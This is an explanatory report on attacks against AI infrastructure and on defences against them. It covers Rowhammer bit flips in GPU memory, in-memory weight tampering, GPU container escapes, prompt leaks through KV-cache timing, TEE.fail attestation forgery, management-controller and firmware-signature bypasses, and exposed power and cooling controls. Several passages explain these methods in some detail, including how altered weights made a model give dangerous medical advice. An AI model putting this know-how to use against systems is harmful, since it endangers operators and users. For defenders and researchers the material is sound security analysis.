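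Researchers have used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. GPU memory is a harder target because it takes longer to answer each request and refreshes more often. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. The University of Toronto researchers tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a GDDR6 workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They had to open a memory row at least 12,300 times within about 23 milliseconds, which took many threads running in parallel.

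The card's memory has a built-in defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only 16 rows in each bank (a subdivision of the memory), so the researchers repeatedly accessed 17 or more at once. After about 30 hours of testing per bank, they found eight bits that flipped across four banks.

### Why one bit can ruin a model

The models in the Toronto experiment stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values, the size of the weight is 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024). A weight of 0.046875, for example, has an exponent of 10 and a fraction of 512. The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes.

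| Bit that flips from 0 to 1 | Exponent | Fraction | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (01010) | 512 | 0.046875 |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 10 (01010) | 513 | About 0.0469 |
| Seventh-lowest bit of the fraction | 10 (01010) | 576 | About 0.0488 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 26 (11010) | 512 | 3,072 |

The highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so the flip multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. That bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes most weights in a typical network. Each layer of a model adds up many products of weights and inputs. If one product is tens of thousands of times too large, the others barely affect the sum, and the later layers receive no useful information.

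Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models. ResNet50's accuracy fell from about 80% to under 0.1% after a single flip in the highest exponent bit. The test had 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. With two other flips, which hit the fraction bits, no model's accuracy fell by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The experiment's conditions favoured the attacker, who could run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with the two taking turns, and error correction was off. The victim also used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, so the attacker could free a piece of memory containing a weak bit and have the victim's weights placed there. The published accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, though about eight attempts were enough on average.

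The same method produced no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, HBM, or on a laptop's RTX 3080. The attack also failed against models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight flips hit the highest exponent bit of a weight.

An operator would soon notice a model that gets nearly everything wrong, so this version of the attack is better suited to sabotage than to deception. Other researchers had shown that flipping carefully chosen bits can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Planting one requires control over which bits flip, and an attacker with eight weak bits in four banks has little choice.

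### Whether error correction stops it

NVIDIA's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, every 16 bytes of data appear to have one byte of check bits. The card can then repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three can look like a single error in a different place. When that happens, the card changes a correct bit and continues with corrupted data.

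Many systems leave ECC off because it slows programs and uses memory. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory.

In 2026, researchers went from damaging models with bit flips to taking over the computer. They targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. A bit flip in the right entry can point the attacker's program at memory that belongs to someone else. *GPUBreach* (2026) shows that an attacker can use this method to steal data, secretly change running code and take control of the main processor.

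The usual protection for the rest of the computer is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. It stops a hijacked GPU from directly overwriting the operating system. But the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to memory shared with the GPU's driver, and GPUBreach got past it. The paper calls for re-evaluating how far drivers should trust the GPU.

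ECC would still have stopped all of these attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to flip so many bits that some fell close together. Their comparison of attacks on the A6000 with ECC off shows how many more bits flipped.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the researchers achieved | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image models | Yes |
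| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the computer, IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the computer, even with ECC on | No |

Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows, which they needed to confuse the built-in defence. Trying to open the important rows more often had not worked, because a GPU merges repeated requests for the same data. GPUThor avoids this by spreading the requests over separate groups of threads and different parts of the row. The researchers also found that the defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, so the attack can hammer hard for several intervals and use decoys only at the end. With ECC off, these changes cut the time for a complete takeover of the A6000 from almost 22 hours to about one minute.

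With ECC on, testing four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one triple flip that it missed. Each detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. An attacker could cause about one such error an hour. A reset in the cloud can take 20 minutes, so the machine could be out of service for more than five hours a day.

Taking over the computer was also possible with ECC on, but it took about four days of preparation, followed by an attack of less than two minutes. The triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for a takeover only if the IOMMU was off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes takeovers on four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates a takeover with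 ECC on only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on.

ECC is therefore still worth having, because it stops the four weaker attacks and lengthens a one-minute attack to four days. NVIDIA's August 2026 guidance, summarised for research computing centres by OSG (2026), recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. The GPUThor paper points out that this monitoring has a gap, because the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

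The danger looks smaller for the largest AI companies, because the leading data-centre GPUs use HBM and GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards tested. It also failed on GDDR6X cards and newer GDDR6 ones. These results don't prove that those cards are safe. GPU memory also seemed fairly resistant when GPUHammer caused only a few flips, until the same laboratory found a better pattern.

Operators of shared research machines, where many users can run any GPU program from an ordinary account, probably have the most reason to worry. Neither the GPUThor paper nor OSG's notice reports an attack outside the laboratory. The researchers scheduled their code for release on 15 November, and having the code makes an attack easier to attempt.

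Lin and colleagues warn that dishonest owners could also use the attack to wear out a card and ask for a free replacement. NVIDIA treats a card as defective after nine unrepairable errors in one bank, and the A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

### Changing a model after the checks

An attacker who already controls the server's operating system doesn't need Rowhammer to corrupt memory that the hardware should protect, because they can write to it directly. In October 2026, the hardware security company Eclypsium demonstrated how this could affect a model's answers.

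Careful operators check a model's files on disk before loading them, for example by comparing a checksum with the publisher's. According to the report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a component with enough privileges can change the weights in memory after this check. The file would still pass a second check, but the running model would no longer match it.

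*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two tests. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking medical help immediately. Eclypsium said the attack could take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

The attacker must first control a privileged part of the system. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, names the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Firmware and attached devices are other possible targets, and a flawed management controller could provide a way in. The minute the attack takes presumably doesn't include gaining this control or working out which weights to change. If the victim uses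 an open-weight model, an attacker can work out the changes on their own computer, but they would first have to steal a copy of a secret model.

An attacker with that much control could also do simpler things, such as altering answers before they reach users or reading users' prompts. Changing the weights in memory has the advantage of leaving the files and the serving software untouched. Restarting the model would normally reload the correct weights, removing the attack and much of the evidence.

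An attacker might prefer a less noticeable result than the Taiwan and chest-pain answers. The report warns that a small change could make a coding model choose an unsafe software package or weaken the checks on security certificates. A programmer who accepted the suggestion would have no particular reason to suspect the server. This attack was not tested.

According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this path. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration.

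How well an IOMMU protects memory depends on what the attacker already controls. It should stop a hijacked network card from writing to memory the card isn't permitted to use. But the operating system sets the IOMMU's rules, so an attacker who controls the operating system can change them. Protecting a model from its own host requires hardware that blocks the host's access to the model's memory. This hardware exists, but operators have to choose it and configure it correctly.

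Eclypsium sells products that check firmware and hardware, so it benefits from attention to the problem. Two independent hardware-security experts reportedly endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed two US security agencies. The company thinks China, Russia or the United States could use these methods against selected users, but it has presented no evidence that any of them has done so.

### Escaping from a GPU container

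Many GPU clouds run customers' programs in containers on shared machines. An ordinary container can't use a GPU, so operators install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. The toolkit needs high privileges on the host because it has to change what a container can reach.

In July 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that it named NVIDIAScape. When the toolkit started a container, one of its helper programs accepted settings from the container's image. A malicious image could use a setting to make the helper load the attacker's code, which then ran on the host with full privileges. The attack needed an image definition of only three lines. Wiz had demonstrated it that May at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin.

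The attacker starts by running their own container on a shared GPU server, which some clouds sell as a service. From the host, the attacker could read or change other customers' models and data. Eclypsium lists the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.0, among its examples of neglected risks in AI data centres.

Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments contained a vulnerable version. Most of those probably didn't run strangers' container images, so another customer could have attacked far fewer of them. An attacker would first have to trick a company that runs only its own containers into using a malicious image, for example through a supply-chain compromise.

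The flaw was a software mistake that version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed, whereas no update can fix memory chips that are prone to Rowhammer. Wiz had already found another escape flaw in the toolkit in September 2024 (CVE-2024-0132), and NVIDIA's first fix for it was incomplete.

In clouds that give each customer a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container is still confined to their own virtual machine. Wiz advised operators not to rely on containers alone to separate customers. Its disclosure described a demonstration and named no victims.

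### What a fast answer gives away

Customers can also learn about each other without breaking the isolation between them. When a prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, the serving engine can reuse the results in its KV cache and start answering sooner. An attacker who sends a guessed opening and gets an unusually fast reply can conclude that somebody recently sent the same words.

Guessing a whole prompt at once would be impractical. If a model recognises 50,000 tokens and the secret is five tokens long, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible combinations. An attacker who can confirm each token before guessing the next needs at most 250,000 guesses. Using a language model to suggest likely words first can reduce that number much further.

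The success of this kind of guessing depends heavily on how the engine divides its cache. SGLang can reuse results one token at a time, which makes guessing easier. vLLM by default stores results in blocks of 16 tokens, so a guess has to match a complete block before the reply gets faster.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack in *InputSnatch*. They were about 87% accurate at identifying how much of a guess matched the cache. In a test with medical questions, they recovered the exact disease in the user's prompt 62% of the time. The rest of a medical prompt is often predictable, so the attacker mainly has to guess the disease. These rates would be much lower for a long, unusual letter.

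Attackers can use the order of a server's responses as well as their timing. In *I Know What You Asked* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues exploited SGLang's scheduler, which saved work by giving priority to requests whose openings were already in the cache. They sent several guesses together and looked at which response came back first, so small network delays mattered less.

The best evidence about real services comes from *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) by Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford University. They tested 17 commercial providers and found that seven, including OpenAI, shared a cache between different customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them. The team measured whether one of its own accounts could detect another's prompt and did not try to recover strangers' text.

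An attacker would have to use the same model as the victim and guess the prompt before the engine deletes the cached results. Thousands of similar requests also cost money and look odd in a log. No known theft of prompts has used this method, but the victim would notice nothing, and the provider would see only repetitive but otherwise ordinary use. Giving each customer a separate cache stops leaks between customers, but the engine then has to repeat work that a shared cache would avoid.

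### Encrypting a model while it runs

Companies usually encrypt data on disk and on the network, but a processor ordinarily needs it in readable form. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while it is being processed, so that a customer doesn't have to trust the owner of the machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies it to three parties who may not trust one another: the model's owner, the data's owner and the company running the servers.

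The main processor creates a virtual machine whose memory the host can't read. The GPU starts in a confidential mode that blocks outside access to its memory. The GPU and the virtual machine then agree on encryption keys and encrypt everything they send each other. NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt the data in its own memory. The design relies on the access block and on the memory being inside the same sealed package as the GPU's processor.

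This protection is only useful if customers can check that it is on. In a step called attestation, the processor and the GPU each produce a signed report of their hardware and software, which the customer or a trusted service checks. The model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only after the reports pass. On Kubernetes, software called Confidential Containers can run existing programs in these protected virtual machines without anyone rewriting them.

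NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against a host administrator who tries to read a customer's memory and against anyone who copies the encrypted weights from a disk. It excludes side channels, physical attacks and flaws in the serving software inside the virtual machine. An attacker could still use a malicious video to take over an old version of vLLM, for example, or learn users' prompts through a shared cache.

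The GPUHammer paper notes that confidential mode assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine. An attacker then shares the card with no other user whose model weights could be damaged. The mode should also make Eclypsium's attack from the operating system much harder, because the host can no longer access the model's memory.

### What the protection costs

The slowdown from confidential computing depends mostly on how much data crosses between the main processor and the GPU, since calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a speed loss of less than 7% for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for large models with long prompts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss of 4–8%.

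Confidential computing reduces throughput much more when the GPU doesn't have enough memory and has to keep exchanging data with the main processor. In *PipeLLM* (2025), Tan, Tan and colleagues measured losses of up to 52.8% for a model with 30 billion weights and 88.2% for one with 66 billion. They cut the loss to under 20% by predicting which data the GPU would need and encrypting it in advance. A company whose model fits easily in its GPUs' memory can reasonably expect a smaller loss.

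Speed may not be the main obstacle to adopting confidential computing. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. The survey found that 75% of organisations were adopting it, with 18% using it in production and 57% running pilots, and that 84% of respondents had difficulty checking attestation reports.

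### TEE.fail and borrowed reports

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, also attacked attestation. The team used parts costing less than $1,000 to build a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The traffic was encrypted, but writing the same data to the same address always produced the same encrypted result. The team used these repeated patterns to work out secret keys, including one that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports.

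With that key, an unprotected server can pass as a protected Intel machine, even if another company made its processor. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine. The researchers could therefore present a valid report from their own GPU as proof that another GPU was running in confidential mode, without breaking the GPU's encryption. A user would then send private conversations to a machine that processed them in readable form.

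The attacker needs physical access to a server and administrator rights on it, but it doesn't have to be the victim's server. Someone could extract a key from their own machine and use it to make other machines look trustworthy until Intel or the customer stopped accepting that key. A dishonest hosting company would have everything it needed, and protection against the hosting company is a main reason for buying confidential computing.

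Intel and AMD, like NVIDIA, do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks. That is a reasonable limit for a company whose servers are in its own locked building. It is less reassuring for a customer renting GPUs from a small provider in another country, who can check the attestation report but cannot inspect the room where the machine is kept. The researchers presented no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail against real customers. A customer would have trouble detecting a forged report, since it would pass the normal check.

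## Data-centre management, power and cooling systems

To keep running, servers depend on the controllers that start and stop each machine, and on the building's power and cooling. Ordinary security software doesn't run on most of this equipment. Confidential computing, which can stop a server's owner from reading a customer's data, can't keep the server running.

| System | What it does | Who can normally reach it |
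|---|---|---|
| Management controller (BMC) | Starts, stops and monitors a server and replaces its firmware | Administrators on the management network, and partly the server's own operating system |
| GPU monitoring | Reports GPU temperature, power use and errors | Monitoring programs on the internal network |
| Network fabric | Carries data between GPU servers | The servers, and the administrators who configure the switches |
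| Building control | Adjusts cooling and airflow, and oversees fire and safety systems | Facilities staff and contractors, sometimes remotely |
| Power distribution and backup | Feeds the racks and switches to batteries or generators in an outage | Electrical staff, maintenance firms and monitoring programs |
| Liquid cooling | Pumps coolant past the chips and passes the heat to the building's cooling system | Facilities staff and the building-control system |

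The fabric matters most during training, when thousands of GPUs may have to exchange results before any of them can continue. An attacker who controlled its switches could halt the training run or copy any traffic the servers hadn't encrypted.

### The MegaRAC login bypass

AMI's MegaRAC is controller software that many manufacturers build into their servers. It lets a server's operating system send commands to that server's own controller. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* describes how an attacker could use this feature to gain administrator access without a password. MegaRAC identified requests from the server itself by a header, a line of text that the sender includes in a web request. An attacker could therefore write a header that made a request appear to come from the server.

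The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, has the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek names HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as affected manufacturers. Network World reports that NVIDIA and Supermicro also use MegaRAC, and that HPE released a fix in March 2025 for the Cray XD670, a server used for AI. Dell's servers use different controller software.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists what an attacker could do with this access, from installing ransomware to damaging the hardware with excessive voltage. An attacker could also restart a server repeatedly, and the operator could stop this only by going to the machine. Eclypsium, which found the flaw, warns that an attacker could spread from one controller to thousands of others on the same management network.

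In June 2025 CVE-2024-54085 became the first management-controller flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The entry, reproduced in NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, gave US federal agencies until 16 July to act. It lists no victims, so it is unclear whether attackers targeted any AI servers.

The controller works independently of the server's operating system, so reinstalling that system wouldn't remove such an intruder. Cloud companies that rent out whole GPU servers have the same problem when they wipe a machine between customers. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious controller firmware could remain on a rented server and affect the next customer. The operator has to check the controller's accounts and settings and reload its firmware from a trusted copy.

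Researchers have since found a similar flaw in Cisco's server controllers. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reports that it lets an unauthenticated attacker gain administrator access to the controller. Cisco fixed it and nine other flaws in April 2026.

Operators usually put controllers on a separate network, but an intruder who has already taken over a server may not need that network to reach its controller. *LightsOut* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the hardware connections between the two. On two ASPEED controller chips, the server can read and write all of the controller's memory unless the firmware switches the connection off. On some HPE and Dell machines, the controller can read and write part of the server's memory without the operating system detecting it. An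 attacker could therefore use a server to reach its controller, or a controller to reach its server. Access to the server's memory might also help them change a model's weights while it runs.

### Supermicro's firmware check

Supermicro's controllers are supposed to reject any firmware update without a valid digital signature. The signature covers several parts of the update file, and a table lists where those parts are. The controller read this table from the uploaded file, so an attacker could edit it. The attacker could move the genuine code to an unused part of the file, put malicious code in its old place and change the table to match. The controller would then check the genuine code but run the malicious code.

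NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, which Supermicro fixed in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the firmware security company Binarly bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw on another board. That board had a "root of trust", a hardware feature meant to keep altered firmware from starting. The feature checked only the bootloader, the first program to run, so Binarly could change the code that ran after it.

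Supermicro patched both flaws, but Binarly bypassed both patches. The next patches came out in January 2026, a year after the first. Ivanov (2026) examined them in *Have you patched?* and concluded that they work, with two reservations. Supermicro still signs its firmware with the same keys, although other checks now block downgrades to the vulnerable versions. On the newer board, the added checks run inside the controller's ordinary operating system, so an attacker who already has full control of that system might be able to bypass them.

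To use any of these bypasses, an attacker needs administrator access to the controller or must trick an administrator into installing the file, a risk described in Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. Such an attacker can already do a lot of damage, but the bypass also lets them put malicious code on the controller's own memory chip, where it keeps running after the operator reinstalls the server or changes every password. Even a firmware update might not remove the code, since it could interfere with the update.

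CISA assessed one of the September bypasses days after its disclosure. It knew of no exploitation and did not think attackers could automate the attack (GCVE, 2025). Binarly has published sample files that demonstrate the bypasses, which makes it easier for others to use the bypasses on boards that still have old firmware.

### Crashing the GPU monitor

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads the temperature, memory use, power consumption and errors of the GPUs in a server and publishes them for monitoring programs on a web page that requires no login. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers with this page open to the internet. In four scans between March and May 2026, these pages listed over 12,000 GPUs, which Lava valued at about $100 million.

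About a quarter of the servers (some 500) also exposed debugging pages. A visitor can set how long some of these pages keep a request open, and enough simultaneous requests use up the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava first blamed careless operators, but then found the same pages in NVIDIA's official, unmodified container. NVIDIA announced the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, on 28 July, and Markovic described Lava's study on 9 October. The scans took place before the announcement, so they don't show how many servers were still vulnerable in October.

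The flaw lets an attacker read a description of the hardware and crash the exporter, which cuts off the operator's monitoring, but it doesn't give control of the GPUs. Lava says a crash may also disrupt AI workloads. The severity score of 8.2 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) could suggest something worse. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists no known exploitation at publication and only a partial technical impact. The attack leaves nothing behind that would require a reinstallation. Restarting the exporter restores monitoring, but the attacker can crash it again until the operator updates it or restricts access to its page.

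Losing the monitor matters more if the operator relies on it for security. For example, in its guidance on Rowhammer, NVIDIA tells operators to watch for memory errors, which the exporter can collect. An attacker could crash the exporter before starting an attack that would otherwise raise an alarm.

CVE-2026-0481, a flaw in AMD's monitoring tool, let outsiders change GPU settings. It affected only the Debian Linux version. AMD argues that firewalls and separated networks greatly reduce the risk in modern data centres. That is true where operators have them, but Lava's scans found nearly 300 organisations that had left NVIDIA's equivalent tool open to everyone.

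### How exposed power and cooling are

Data centres use the same kinds of control equipment as factories and office buildings. Many of these devices communicate through BACnet or Modbus, older protocols whose designers assumed that only trusted equipment would be on the network. Neither protocol normally checks who sent a command, so an intruder on that network may be able to change a temperature setting without exploiting a flaw.

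*State of CPS Security*, a July 2026 study by Claroty, which sells protection for industrial equipment, covers more than 750,000 devices in large data centres. Of the 174,577 devices that belong to power, cooling and other building infrastructure, 993 were directly on the internet (0.57%, although the study's figure is 0.4%). Another 32,157, or 18%, were "one hop away", meaning they communicated with a system that made risky connections to the internet.

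Power distribution units, the controllable power strips that feed the racks, had the highest share one hop away, at 41%, compared with 33% for heating and cooling systems and 14% for building-management systems. An attacker would still have to take over the system in between and then reach the device from there. The 18% therefore reflects possible routes, many of which may not be usable. Claroty also found that 88% of building-management systems used insecure protocols and 40% had outdated firmware, which would make the last step easier.

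*An Invisible Attack Surface*, by the security company TrendAI, reports 6,300 control devices on the internet with recorded locations within a kilometre of 1,063 US data centres. TrendAI acknowledges that it can't link the devices to particular buildings, so many could be in nearby offices or across town. The locations came from internet providers' records, which often place a whole block of addresses at a city centre. The 6,300 devices shared 82 locations, and 925 of them had identical coordinates.

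The same problem weakens TrendAI's comparison of old and new sites. TrendAI gives an exposure rate of 13.1% for data centres from 2021 onwards and 4.9% for those from before 2010, and suggests that hurried construction may explain the difference. But the newer sites might just be in cities with more exposed devices. Sixteen of the devices came from Vertiv or its Liebert brand, which specialise in data-centre equipment, so they are a better reason for concern than the total.

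An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps servers running on batteries during an outage, and a network card lets staff manage it remotely. Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* describes a flaw in Vertiv's cards, CVE-2025-46412, that let a visitor skip the login by adding certain words to a web address. Claroty used the flaw to upload a new password and log in. An attacker who did the same could use the UPS to switch off everything it powers.

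The researchers bought a second-hand card and ran it on a workbench without the UPS it belongs in. The demonstration is strong evidence that a stranger could take over the card, but it didn't test a data centre's power supply. A large site has many power supplies and often two separate feeds to each rack, but Claroty says the backup equipment may have the same flaw, in which case an attacker could switch off both. Vertiv has released updates for the cards.

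Claroty also found a chain of severe flaws in the Trane Tracer SC+, a widely used heating and cooling controller. US officials have known about this kind of risk for years. CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* tells organisations to find every UPS they own and make sure nobody can reach it from the internet.

### Claims and real attacks

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of confirmed sabotage of an AI data centre through its power or cooling controls. The closest claim came in April 2026, when the threat-intelligence company Vecert said that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked a French data centre called STOR and the power-equipment maker Alpha Technologies. The attackers claimed access to 120,000 uninterruptible power supplies on 6,000 networks.

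Claroty repeats this account and calls it a significant breach, but its evidence consists of Vecert's statements and the attackers' own pictures of control screens. The pictures could show that someone had logged in to a monitoring service, but they don't show that the attackers could switch anything off. Neither company reports that a data centre lost power.

In August the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data from CyrusOne, a data-centre operator whose customers include Microsoft and Meta. TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* reports a $13 million ransom demand and says the allegedly stolen data includes customer records, contracts and diagrams of facilities. The diagrams could help someone plan a break-in, but the group didn't claim to control any equipment.

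Attackers have caused damage through cooling controls outside data centres. *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks* (Matishak, 2026) reports that hackers remotely raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of European supermarkets, spoiling food that may have been worth millions of euros. Someone also tampered with cooling units at three French blood banks. *US agencies warn of refrigeration hacks amid suspected attacks on military bases* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that freezers at several shops on US military bases switched to heating or defrosting in August 2026, and that officials suspect Iran-linked hackers.

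On 5 November, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned operators to secure their refrigeration controllers. The warning lists healthcare, transport, food and chemicals as sectors that depend on them, but not data centres. CISA says attackers could cause fires as well as spoil goods, according to Climate Control News' *Refrigeration under cyber attack* (2026). Data-centre cooling plants differ from supermarket freezers, but the attacks show that some people are willing to cause physical damage by tampering with cooling equipment, and that controllers exposed to the internet give them the opportunity.

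An outage alone isn't evidence of an attack. The Ukrainian cloud provider De Novo lost power for 14 minutes when an automatic switch failed during maintenance and cut the site off from its batteries and generators. The failure took major companies and government services offline, but Kyiv Independent's *Most online services restored in Ukraine after data center outage* reports no sign of a cyber attack. Physical attacks, such as the October 2026 drone strike described in DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*, are a separate danger that software updates can't prevent.

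### When the cooling stops

Suppose an attacker closes a valve and stops a rack's cooling loop from passing heat to the building. The rack uses 120 kW, about as much as a densely packed rack of recent AI servers, and the loop holds 200 kg of water. Assume the pump keeps the water moving, the servers stay at full power and all the heat goes into the water. Warming 1 kg of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules, so the water warms by 120,000 ÷ (200 × 4,186), or about 0.14 °C, each second.

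| Situation | Heat | Water being warmed | Time to warm by 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat removal stops | 120 kW | 200 kg | About 3.5 minutes |
| The same, with the servers slowed to half power | 60 kW | 200 kg | About 7 minutes |
| The pump stops as well | 120 kW | 10 kg inside the rack | About 10 seconds |

The metal in the rack would also absorb some heat, which would lengthen the last of these times in particular. The hot rack in Claroty's example produces 100,000 BTU an hour, or about 29 kW, and would take about 14 minutes to warm the same 200 kg of water by 30 °C. In the AI rack, a technician who received an alarm might not reach the machine in time, so the protection has to be automatic.

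Several safeguards would normally act before the chips suffered damage. The cooling unit raises an alarm when the water gets too warm or flows too slowly, and at some sites the alarm also shuts down the servers automatically. The GPUs slow down at a set temperature to produce less heat. If they keep getting hotter, they shut down, and the management controller may switch off the whole server.

An attacker inside the building-control system might be able to silence its alarms, and one inside the management controller could disable its automatic shutdown. The chips' built-in temperature limits should work without either system, so the most likely result is an outage and the loss of any training since the last saved copy of the model, with little permanent damage. An attacker who only wants to interrupt a training run doesn't have to defeat these safeguards, because a protective shutdown also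 stops the run.

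## Defences in use and the evidence for them

Chips have built-in temperature limits that work without anyone monitoring them. Most other defences of AI infrastructure depend on how operators configure their software, networks and keys. Operators of ordinary web servers have used most of these defences for years, but many AI products come without them.

### Logins and private networks

Requiring a login makes a server check who is calling before it does any work, and a private network keeps outsiders from reaching the server. Microsoft recommends both for AI gateways and advises against exposing management pages to the internet. Sysdig advises operators to keep an inventory of everything they expose, including servers they think of as experiments.

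Some of the best evidence for logins as a defence comes from products that include one. In Intruder's survey, about 0.2% of Open WebUI installations were open to anyone without a login, compared with 31% of Ollama servers. Open WebUI requires an account by default, whereas Ollama has no login of its own. The people who install the two products may differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap of about 150 to one.

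A login doesn't always keep attackers out. Nearly a tenth of the gateways in Wiz's scan accepted a default key or required none, and attackers probably used software flaws to get past the logins of Kestra and LiteLLM. Putting a server on a private network helps in these cases because outsiders can't reach it. This costs little money, but staff working elsewhere need a secure connection to the network, and it doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside.

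Larger companies can also route every request through a gateway that checks which application sent it. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* describes quotas that limit how much each AI agent can use a model, and rate limits that slow down an agent an attacker has taken over. The gateway enforces these limits, so the agent can't bypass them as long as the gateway is secure and the agent has no other route to the model.

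### Outbound filtering and the metadata service

A gateway normally needs to contact only a few model providers and its own database. Microsoft therefore recommends blocking all other outgoing traffic, especially to bare IP addresses and unusual ports. The intruder in Microsoft's LiteLLM case had three programs for sending out stolen keys, but all three used web requests, so a rule restricting destinations would have applied to all of them. Malware can also hide data in the domain names it looks up, so Microsoft advises operators to filter and record those lookups.

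An attacker can get round such a filter by using a permitted destination. PoeLLM found its control server through a poem on GitHub, which many companies can't block, and the Hugging Face intruder ran its control server on public services. The filter also needs maintenance, since a missing entry can stop a model download or a software update.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) needs an extra precaution because the attacker's most valuable target is often the cloud's metadata service. Amazon's newer version of this service requires each query to include a session token, which the caller must first obtain with a special type of request. A server tricked into fetching a picture usually sends only a simple request, so the service rejects it. Google's and Microsoft's clouds require a special header for the same reason. Amazon operators have to disable the older version, because a machine that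 accepts both remains vulnerable.

This doesn't stop an intruder who can run commands on the machine, since they can request a token, as any program there can. The remaining protection is to give the machine few permissions.

Checks inside the application have a poor record, as the redirect flaws in LMDeploy and MLflow showed. vLLM avoids such flaws if operators both list the domains it may fetch media from and turn off redirects.

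### Keys that expire and keys with limits

A stolen key does less harm if it expires soon. Instead of storing a permanent key, a program can request one from an identity service that lasts perhaps an hour. After the October LiteLLM compromise, attackers began testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the malicious upload. A one-hour credential stolen at the time of the upload would have expired by then. But in the case Wiz followed, someone tested the keys within 30 minutes. An intruder who stays on a machine can also keep requesting new keys.

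Limiting what a key can do also helps. Uber's provider could reach only one storage area, and the key stolen from Fireworks couldn't change Cursor's data, though the intruders still copied what they found. By contrast, the AI agents at LiteLLM had a GitHub token with the organisation owner's full permissions, which let the attacker switch off the rules for approving releases.

Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. In the Jet Night case that Google Threat Intelligence Group described, the attacker made at least 62,500 requests an hour. At $2 a request, a limit of $1,000 a day would have stopped the requests after about half a minute, instead of letting the bill approach $1 million.

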